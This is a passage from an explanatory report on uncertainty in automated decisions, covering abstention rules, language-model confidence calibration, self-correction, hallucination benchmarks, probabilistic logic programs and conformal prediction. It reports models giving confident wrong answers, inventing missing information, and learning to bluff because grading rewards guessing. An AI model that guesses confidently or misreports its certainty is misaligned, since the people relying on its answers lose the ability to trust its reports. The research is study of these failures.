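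A general test is also unnecessary where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model may struggle to read the line amounts on a crumpled invoice, but a program can easily add up the amounts it read and compare the sum with the printed total. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain check digits that reveal any single misread digit. These checks need no score or assumption about which documents are unfamiliar. But they verify only part of the answer, since a fraudster's account number also has valid check digits.

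When no such check exists, a program can abstain. The standard way to decide when is *Chow's rule*, which Chow published in 1957 and developed in 1970. It compares average costs, as the formula for choosing a threshold does, but works for any number of possible answers. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, A the cost of passing the case to a person, and p the probability that the best guess is right. If a right answer costs nothing, the program should abstain when:

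1 − p > A / W

Suppose a program sorts documents into invoices, reminders and contracts. If a wrong label costs 10 euros and a clerk's review costs 1 euro, the program should send a document to the clerk whenever its best guess has less than a 90 percent chance of being right. If a wrong label cost 50 euros, that threshold would rise to 98 percent. Qian concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

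Like the threshold formula, Chow's rule needs a correct probability, so it has all the score's weaknesses. Citing earlier work, Qian adds that when a model is limited in what it can learn, the best rule for abstaining may need a separate function rather than a threshold on the model's confidence.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models* (Kim, 2022) builds such a function as a second model that predicts where a first model will be wrong. The first model can be any program that answers yes or no, including a set of rules, which has no score to calibrate. The second model learns from cases with known answers. For each new input, it estimates the first model's error rate and how uncertain that estimate is, which depends on how many similar cases it has seen.

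Kim tested this on a data set about locating a device indoors from wireless signals. A program called RIPPER learned if-then rules from one part of the data, and the second model learned from RIPPER's errors in another, overlapping part. The second model identified a region where RIPPER was probably wrong, and it abstained where the error rate was hard to judge or where it had no observations.

This improves on a rule that always answers, because the second model can learn from errors that the first model's output doesn't reveal. Kim designed it for unfamiliar inputs of any kind, but it still assumes that inputs with similar measurements have similar error rates. A forged invoice with the same measurements as a genuine one would get the same low error estimate.

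## How well language models judge their own answers

A language model might well catch the box of printer paper for 94,000 euros, even if nobody has written a rule about paper. It could also catch an invoice dated 31 February, or notice that "delivery" is a poor label for a message about a hot plug. This broad knowledge makes language models the strongest candidates for a general sense check. A program can use one to judge another model's guess or its own answer, and there are five common ways to do it. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, the unit in which these models generate text.)

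| Method | What the program does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads how probable the model made the tokens of its answer | Almost none, if the provider supplies them |
| Stated confidence | Asks for a number from 0 to 100 along with the answer | A few more tokens |
| Repeated answers | Asks the same question several times and compares the replies | A full request each time |
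| Second pass | Returns the answer to the same model and asks it to check | One or two more requests |
| Another model as judge | Sends the answer to a different model | One more request, perhaps to a dearer model |

### Asking for a number

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking each model every question three times. Some questions required precise arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

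They measured the results with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

Each score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25 percent confidence scores about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst by far at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models, so a company can't assume that a newer model gives better confidence ratings.

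The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the confidence ratings, and lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7 percent of answers right. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence tended to be higher when it was right. For the volunteer, who got 70.5 percent right, the same calculation gives 0.208, about twice the actual score. The volunteer therefore seems to have been better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one person is a very small sample.

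Models may find it harder to judge their answers in real work than in the *ConfidenceBench* test. An answer about the colour of a kiosk is obviously a guess, but a wrong reading of an invoice looks much like a correct one. The test doesn't show how well a model can pick out the wrong readings among 1,000 similar invoices.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects to the method itself, arguing that training teaches a model how people express confidence, not how often they are right. It also cites evidence that self-assessments get worse after a distribution shift. The criticism seems fair for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

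### Reading the probabilities instead

The shop's program could have read the model's probabilities for the labels, 55 percent for "delivery" and 40 percent for "safety", instead of asking the model for a rating. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that uncertainty calculated from token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does.

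In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues popularized the idea of having language models judge their own answers. They asked a model whether its own answer was true and read the probability it gave to the word "True", as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. Larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

The method has since become harder to use, because providers of the leading commercial models often withhold the probabilities and later stages of training can distort them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities match its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards preferred answers, and less closely afterwards. The probabilities also depend on wording. If a model splits its probability between "94 euros" and "EUR 94", each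 looks doubtful even though both mean the same amount.

A model may contain better information about its errors than either method reveals. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal numbers. The confidence the models stated depended on a different, almost unrelated pattern. The *cosine similarity* between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal considerably reduced calibration error in every model tested. A company that rents a model over the internet can't make this adjustment because it has no access to the internal numbers.

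### Asking the same question again

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A program that received only the first reply would have had no sign of the error, but one that compared all three could have discarded them because they differed.

Chatbots still give inconsistent answers. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five of them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, for a report called *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several correctly dated England's last major football title to 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others. The chatbots gave right and wrong answers in the same confident tone. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot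 at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent.

Li and Hai's tests of voting suggest that asking a model the same question again can't reveal an error it makes every time. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots gave an asylum seeker's weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. The old figure may have appeared more often in their training text.

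### Asking the model to check its answer

In their 2023 paper *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet*, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers when reviewing them without outside information. They also found that some earlier successes had depended on telling the model which answers were wrong.

Newer results are better, but they depend on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models their own answers to revise, without hints. One task, SAT, was to find true/false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The table gives percentages of all questions.

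| Model | SAT, right before → after | HLE, right before → after | HLE answers changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 9.3 |

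On SAT, the second pass corrected many answers and spoiled at most 2.1 percent. On HLE, four of the five models lost more than half of their initially correct answers. Their total scores still rose because they had many more wrong answers to change, but the second pass looks more like a second attempt than a check. A shop that used such a pass on its customers' messages might correct some labels and spoil many that were right.

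Stav and colleagues also found that models gained more from a second pass on tasks whose answers are easy to check (a correlation of 0.65 across the parts of a reasoning test). They didn't compare the second pass with a fresh attempt of the same length, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored slightly lower.

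Models can now also correct themselves before they finish an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that even models without special training in reasoning could recover from them. But *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

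### Asking a different model

A different model used as the judge may not repeat the first one's mistake, but models from different companies share many errors, as the experiments on voting showed. The judge also makes errors of its own. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to decide whether other models had declined to answer a question. In a sample checked against human verdicts, the judge was right 88 percent of the time.

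If errors were rare, most of such a judge's alarms would be false, as with the duplicate model. If 20 of 1,000 invoices were misread, and the judge was 88 percent accurate on both right and wrong readings, only 13 percent of its alarms would be justified. A stronger judge would do better, and the company can measure how much better by having clerks check a sample of its verdicts.

### Questions that have no answer

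A model that reads invoices should also recognise when it can't answer, for instance when the scanner has cut off the total. *AbstentionBench* tests this with more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Kirichenko and colleagues also deleted everything except the final question from mathematics and science problems. A model passed if it declined to answer, asked for more information or pointed out the problem.

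Abstention results for 20 models ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Surprisingly, models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less often on average than the same models without it. They often invented information missing from the question, and some gave a definite answer after writing doubts in their reasoning. Letting them reason at greater length made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at abstaining.

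These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal activity differs between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models still fail to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a carefully written instruction improved abstention. Part of the problem therefore seems to be what training teaches models to do when an answer is doubtful.

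### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training and grading both encourage guessing. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in the text follow no pattern, such as birthdays, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. They prove that if 20 percent of the birthday facts appear only once in the text, the model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how many others the text omits, and a model that imitates the text well will produce plausible dates for those too. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the text, as pretraining encourages.

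Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". For example, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average.

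Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The model that guesses scores 70 and the one that declines scores 60, although the model that guesses has given 30 wrong answers and the other has given none.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t and subtract t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

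p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only when p is greater than the target t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (For 75 percent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the guesser's score falls to 70 − 90 = −20, while the careful model's score stays at 60. The same reasoning applies to choosing a payment threshold from the costs of the two errors.

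Other researchers emphasize different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently, on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could avoid this by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof appears to count any departure from the right answer, including a refusal, as a hallucination.

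According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident answers to hesitant ones. A model can therefore learn to bluff even if every public test penalises bluffing. This seems a serious objection to the idea that better tests would be enough. The incentive argument explains why a model would guess when its chances are low, but not why some models in *ConfidenceBench* estimated those chances so badly. A penalty can teach a model when to stop guessing only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right.

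*AbstentionBench* offers some support for the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different stages of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

### What changed when wrong answers began to cost points

One ranking now works roughly as Kalai and colleagues suggest, with a penalty of one point. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right:

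hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The table draws on the 2025 paper and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from November 2026. The shares of wrong answers and both 2026 figures marked "about" are calculated from the figures in these sources.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% |
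| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | about 59% | 5% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two thirds of the time rather than declining. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right and declines far more often. If a rule acted on every full answer, roughly one action in four would be wrong with Claude Fable 5.1 and one in 14 with Gemini 4 Carbon. A company that compared only accuracy would choose Claude Fable 5.1, the worse model for such a rule.

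The best score has risen quickly. At first, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the leader had 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score was 33 by April 2026 and 44 in September, and Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 54 on a version without the questions that had become too easy. A model could score 54 without any errors by answering 54 percent of the questions correctly and declining the rest, though Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes 54 out of 100 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

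The hallucination rate alone can also mislead, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

The improvement fits the incentive argument but doesn't prove it, because developers changed much else in the same year. The fit is stronger because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the test among the nine in Artificial Analysis' main ranking. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model raises its expected score by giving any answer with more than a 50 percent chance of being right. The invoice company needs a chance of about 96 percent before it pays without a clerk, so a model that does well on this test could still guess far too readily for that company.

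### Running a test or checking a proof

The alternative to a model's judgement is a check whose result doesn't depend on the model. If a language model writes a program, a computer can run it on cases with known results. The check takes little effort once somebody has written the cases, but it covers only those cases.

A proof checker such as Lean is a stricter test of a mathematical proof than a language model's own judgment, because it accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules. The proof has to be in a precise formal language, and translating it can take a lot of work. A language model can do the translation, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read the statement.

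Without such a check, even experts struggle to judge a model's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician on the First Proof team, made the same point in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, saying that the models' errors were hard to anticipate because no person who understood the words would make them.

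OpenAI's later releases relied more on Lean. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with formal versions of the proofs. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost at under 2,000 dollars per problem but didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. The Next Web reported that in October the company released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Evidently, the model could do research mathematics but couldn't judge its own proofs well enough for OpenAI to vouch for them.

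Office work rarely allows proofs, but a program can consult outside sources. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models improved with or without outside information, but that the gains were steadier with it. But the information has to match the question. When Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini once took the official total of 14,526 and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. The source was good and the subtraction correct, but the total included arrivals on 1 August. Only comparing the answer with the official half-year figure would have exposed the error.

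### How much of the claim survives

Language models have some useful information about their own errors, so the claim that AI systems lack a general way to judge their guesses is too strong if it means they have none. Models' internal numbers contain signals of accuracy, the best of their stated confidence estimates score about as well as one human volunteer's, and the leading model on *AA-Omniscience* now declines to answer most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong. A language model can also flag an absurd reading that no programmer foresaw, although none of these experiments measures how often it would do so on a company's invoices.

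The evidence still supports the claim that no method works in general. Neither a model's age nor its accuracy shows whether its confidence is trustworthy. Having a model review its answer helps most on problems like Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where a few lines of ordinary code could check the answer. On other problems, it can turn right answers into wrong ones. The formal limits on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs apply to language models too. Current models may still fail on questions with missing information, but this is less certain because the most thorough test used older models.

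The invoice company could therefore use a language model's confidence scores to decide which readings a clerk should check first. Before using the scores to release payments, the company would have to test them against the correct amounts on a large sample of its own invoices, and do so again whenever the model or the invoices change.

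## Carrying the uncertainty through the rules

Once the invoice company has calibrated its scores, it can keep its rules but stop treating guesses as facts. The program passes each score to the rules as a probability, uses the rules to calculate with these probabilities, and makes a single yes-or-no decision at the end.

### One decision at the end

Suppose the four models give a document calibrated scores of 0.96 for "invoice", 0.97 for "known supplier", 0.99 for "below 1,000 euros" and 0.90 for "not a duplicate". If the program accepts any score of 0.9 or more, all four guesses become "true" and it pays. If it keeps the probabilities, it multiplies them:

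0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

Given the costs of the two errors, the document should be paid only if the probability is at least about 0.96. Its probability is lower, so it should go to a clerk. Paying it would cost 85 euros on average, while delaying it would cost about 17.

The multiplication assumes that the four errors are independent. Without this assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.82, if the errors never coincide, to 0.90, if they overlap as much as possible. The document goes to a clerk in either case. But if all four scores were 0.985, the decision would depend on the overlap. The probability would be 0.94 with independent errors, which is too low for payment, and 0.985 if the models were always wrong together.

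The company could also make its separate thresholds safe by raising each to 0.991, since four independent guesses at that level are all right 96.4 percent of the time. But it would then turn away a document with three scores of 0.999 and one of 0.97, even though their product, 0.967, is high enough. Carrying the probabilities through the rules avoids this because strong guesses can make up for a weaker one.

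None of this works if the scores are wrong. Suppose each model gives a score of 0.995 to guesses that are right only 90 percent of the time. The program calculates a probability of 0.98 and pays, but the true probability is 0.66.

### A data type that keeps the error

Programmers would have to write such calculations for every rule. The data type that Bornholt and colleagues propose to prevent uncertainty bugs performs them automatically. A variable of this type holds a *sampling function*, which returns a different plausible value each time the program calls it. For a GPS reading, each call returns one point where the phone might be.

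When a program adds or divides two such values, it records the operation in a Bayesian network instead of calculating a number right away. If a calculation uses the same uncertain position twice, the network contains that position only once, so the program doesn't treat one error as two independent ones.

When the program reaches a condition such as "speed > 4", it draws ten samples of the positions, computes a speed from each, and counts how many exceed 4. A statistical test then checks whether the samples are enough to decide if the condition meets the required probability, which is 50 percent unless the programmer chooses another. If they aren't, the program draws ten more, up to a fixed limit, so clear cases need few samples. Sometimes the evidence supports neither "speed above 4" nor its opposite, and the program takes neither branch. This amounts to abstention, provided the programmer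 has written what should happen in that case.

On the recorded walk, ordinary conditions would have reported a running pace of over 7 mph for 30 seconds, and the new type reduced this to 4 seconds. In the edge detector, requiring a probability of 80 percent raised the share of reported edges that were real from 64 to 99 percent, but lowered the share of real edges found from 100 to 71 percent. The comparison slightly favors the new type, because a programmer could also have reduced the false edges by raising the ordinary threshold from 0.1 to, say, 0.12.

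In the Game of Life, the best results came from using knowledge of the problem. A neighbouring cell is either dead or alive, so its true reading must be 0 or 1. When Bornholt and colleagues rounded each noisy reading to the nearer of the two, the program made no errors at noise levels where the ordinary version got 8 percent of decisions wrong. Rounding still applies a threshold, at 0.5, but few readings fall near it.

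An expert has to supply the error distribution of every input, and the method treats inputs as independent unless the expert specifies otherwise. For a neural network, the program has to run many versions of the network to get one answer. Bornholt and colleagues call their type "not a panacea for machine learning", because not every model has a probabilistic interpretation, and the type covers only errors in generalising from the training data.

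### Rules that calculate with probabilities

In a *probabilistic logic program*, the facts have probabilities and the rules are ordinary logic. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, explain one such language, ProbLog, with a version of the burglar-alarm story. The probability of a burglary is 0.1, that of an earthquake is 0.2, and Mary hears a ringing alarm with probability 0.5. Three rules follow:

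- The alarm rings if there is a burglary.
- The alarm rings if there is an earthquake.
- Mary calls if the alarm rings and she hears it.

ProbLog defines the probability of an answer by adding up all the *possible worlds*, or combinations of facts, in which it is true.

| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Rings |
| Yes | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Rings |
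| No | Yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Rings |
| No | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Silent |

The alarm rings with probability 0.28, so Mary calls with probability 0.14. The same worlds also give the right answer in the case where MYCIN's certainty factors failed. If Mary calls, the probability of a burglary is 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.36. Learning of an earthquake lowers this to 0.10, because the earthquake explains the call.

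DeepProbLog extends ProbLog by letting neural networks supply the probabilities. One network might read a handwritten digit and give a probability for each value from 0 to 9, while a rule adds two digits. The invoice program would need four networks and one rule.

The language accounts only for dependences that someone has written down. If a matching name and a matching logo are separate facts with a probability of 0.6 each, and either is enough, the program calculates 0.84. This is the same double counting as in MYCIN. If both follow from one fact, "the letterhead is genuine", the result is 0.6.

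Exact calculation can also take too long. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 possible worlds, but 40 have about a trillion. ProbLog avoids listing them by turning the rules into a diagram that reuses partial results, but for some rules the diagram becomes too large. Random sampling is slow when the observed event is rare. In one problem, an alarm rings 0.11 percent of the time. Bornholt and colleagues needed 20 seconds to draw 100 samples for it in a probabilistic language other than ProbLog, because nearly every simulated case had no alarm and was useless.

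*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) makes larger programs manageable by splitting them into smaller ones and approximating each part. For example, ten digits have 10 billion combinations but only 91 possible totals, so a program that adds one digit at a time never has to track more than 91 probabilities.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog can also train its networks through the rules when only the final answers are known. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. A network must learn to recognise heads in pictures of the coins, but the training examples are labelled only as wins or losses.

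Suppose the network gives the first coin a 90 percent chance of heads and the second 20 percent, and half the balls are red. The calculated chance of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 96 percent. If the player lost, training lowers both estimates of heads. The first estimate gets the larger correction because its influence on the result is 0.4, compared with 0.05 for the second.

This saves much labelling, but networks can satisfy the rules while learning the wrong concepts, a fault called a *reasoning shortcut*. Suppose the company trains two networks, "known supplier" and "goods ordered", using only records of whether clerks paid and a rule that payment requires both to be true. The "known supplier" network could learn to detect ordered goods, and the "goods ordered" network could learn to detect known suppliers. Every payment would still be correct, so testing payments would not reveal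 the swap. But another rule that skips the check of bank details for known suppliers would now skip it whenever somebody had ordered goods.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, measured this on a digit task designed to cause shortcuts. DeepProbLog got 72 percent of the final answers right but only 13 percent of the digit pairs. The task's design makes this gap unusually large. In ordinary addition, some totals have only one explanation (a total of 0 must be two zeros), which helps the network learn the right digits.

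Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the network the correct intermediate answers for some examples, though this brings back some of the labelling work. It may not be enough when errors can cancel out. In a chest X-ray task, a program counted a patient's symptoms, and its training included the correct symptoms. It got 72 percent of the counts right but only 47 percent of the symptom lists, so for at least a quarter of the X-rays the count was right and the list was wrong.

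### Passing on more than one reading

A program can also carry uncertainty by sending several candidate answers to the next step. Suppose the model that reads invoice amounts assigns probabilities of 0.40 to 940 euros, 0.35 to 9,400 and 0.25 to 9,480. If the program passes on only the most likely reading, the next step treats the invoice as below the 1,000-euro limit, but if it passes on all three, the next step can calculate a 60 percent chance that the amount is above the limit.

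In 2006, Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng applied this idea to language software that works in stages. One stage might analyse a sentence's grammar, and a later one might use that analysis to find who did what to whom. They treated the whole pipeline as a Bayesian network and used random sampling to find the most likely final output. Such a program picks an analysis at random according to its probability, runs the next stage on it, and repeats this many times. The shop's program could similarly have summarised the heater message once as a delivery complaint and once as a safety complaint.

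Each extra candidate requires running the later stages again, and those stages can't recover an answer that is missing from the candidates. Stegmaier and Mikut (2016), in *Fuzzy-based Propagation of Prior Knowledge to Improve Large-Scale Image Analysis Pipelines*, limit the extra work by keeping alternatives only for doubtful results. Their software tracks cells in microscope images of embryos. It scores each detected object from 0 to 1 on how well it matches what biologists expect, such as a typical size. The software discards objects that score below a lower threshold. If an object scores between that threshold and an upper one, the software passes it on together with the earlier stage's result, so that a later stage can, for example, separate two cells that an earlier one merged.

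These numbers are not probabilities. When an object has to meet several expectations, the software takes the lowest number, as MYCIN did. If the invoice program combined its probabilities this way, it would get 0.90, the highest their joint probability could be.

### Training the stages together

An engineer can also let later stages correct earlier ones. *Learning Pipelines with Limited Data and Domain Knowledge* (Sachan, Dubey and colleagues, 2018) describes Nuts&Bolts, a system that translates textbook physics problems into formal statements. Some stages use trained models or existing software to find lines, corners and text in a diagram. Others use hand-written rules, such as "four lines that form a rectangle are a block" and "a circle with two lines tangent to it is a pulley".

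Statements in the system have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If A has degree a and B has degree b, then "A and B" has degree a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. For the four invoice scores this gives 0.82, the same as the worst case under the union bound. "If A, then B" is fully true when b is at least as large as a, and otherwise falls short by a − b. If "these lines form a rectangle" has degree 0.9 and "this is a block" has degree 0.4, the rule that the first implies the second falls short by 0.5. The system looks for the degrees that minimise the weighted total of these shortfalls across all stages together, so strong evidence for a block can raise the degree of a doubtful reading of one of its lines.

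Nuts&Bolts often has several tools for the same job, and it learns how far to trust each one from how well they agree. Sachan and colleagues had to assume that most tools are better than chance, because otherwise the rules would fit equally well if every answer and every level of trust were reversed. They report that the system read the diagrams better than a simple pipeline did and improved the answers to the physics problems. Learning trust from agreement seems risky when tools share errors, as many language models do, because the system would trust them more when they make the same mistake.

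### Sets that probably contain the right answer

The methods so far need good probabilities. *Conformal prediction* instead produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, even when the scores are badly calibrated. Suppose clerks have checked the amounts on 99 invoices. For each invoice, the company subtracts the model's score for the correct amount from 1, then sorts the 99 results. If the 90th smallest is 0.7, the set for a new invoice includes every reading with a score of at least 0.3. On average, at least 90 percent of such sets contain the right amount, as long as the new invoices come from the same distribution as the checked ones. The sets are larger when the scores are poor.

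Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, carry these sets through a program. In an example from Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, a program counts the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. The sets for the ledger's four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The third and fourth digits always count, the first never does, and the second counts only if it is an 8, so the set of possible totals is {2, 3}. A rule that needs at least two large transactions can act because both totals satisfy it, but a rule that needs three should pass the ledger to a person.

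If each of the invoice program's four sets misses the right answer on at most 1 percent of documents, then by the union bound all four contain the right answer on at least 96 percent. More than 4 percent of payments can still be wrong, because the program pays only some of the documents. In *Semiparametric conformal prediction*, Park and Cho (2025) build sets that account for correlations between errors.

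The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024) applies the method to a language model that searches for documents before it answers. When asked repeatedly when the Chicago Cubs last won the World Series before 2016, the model used a passage it had found about their 1945 appearance and answered "1945" every time. With several passages, its answers were 1945, 1907, 1908 and 2014. This set includes the right answer, 1908, but somebody still has to choose among the four years.

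Sets of possible answers can grow too large to be useful. Five images with four possible labels each have 1,024 combinations. In the digit task with shortcuts, the method of Ramalingam and colleagues returned all 100 possible pairs of digits. Bortolotti and colleagues cut this to about 12 by using the rules in both directions, from digits to total and from total to digits. Suppose the possible totals are {7, 8}, the first digit is 3 and the second is 4 or 6. The digits allow only 7 or 9, so the program drops the total 8. The remaining total of 7 then rules out 6 as the second digit, leaving 3 + 4 = 7. This step weakens the guarantee, because if two sets are each right 90 percent of the time, the result is guaranteed to be right only 80 percent of the time.

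For the chest X-rays, sets averaging 1.6 counts contained the right one 88 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a single guess. Part of the gain comes from allowing more than one answer. The guarantee also depends on the rules. It fell to 62 percent in a task where dogs and horses had identical listed features, as did cars and lorries.

Barnaby and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that sets can improve results. Their tool, SmartLabel, uses examples to infer the program a user wants, such as one that crops photographs to show people holding baseball bats. If the detector misses a bat, a method that treats the detector's output as fact rejects the correct program because the result doesn't match the user's example. SmartLabel keeps the program as long as the user's answer is among the possible results, and asks the user further questions. It found the right program in 98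 percent of 112 tasks, compared with at most 65 percent for earlier methods, and needed about five questions on average.

### Why most programs still use thresholds

These experiments mostly compare the new methods with programs that ignore uncertainty, so they don't show how much better the methods would do than thresholds chosen from the costs. The difference probably depends on how many cases are doubtful. If nearly every invoice scored either above 0.999 or below 0.5 on each question, multiplying the scores would hardly change a decision.

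Arshid and colleagues found, in a sample of open-source projects, that many programs don't even use thresholds. The information that better methods need is often missing or misleading. Providers may withhold a language model's probabilities, and a company seldom knows how its models' errors overlap. Bornholt and colleagues compared two phones that draw a circle around the user's position to show the GPS error. One circle covered the true position 95 percent of the time and the other only 68 percent, so the phone with the smaller circle was the less accurate one. The documentation didn't explain this, so they had to work it out themselves.

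A threshold is also easy to explain, while few people in a finance department could check a Bayesian network. The company could get much of the benefit by subtracting each of the four calibrated scores from 1, adding the results, and paying only if the total is below 3.8 percent. This simpler rule would send somewhat more documents to clerks than necessary, because it counts overlapping errors more than once. But the company wouldn't need to know how the errors depend on each other, and an auditor could check the sum by hand.

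## Replacing the rules with learning, or keeping them as guards

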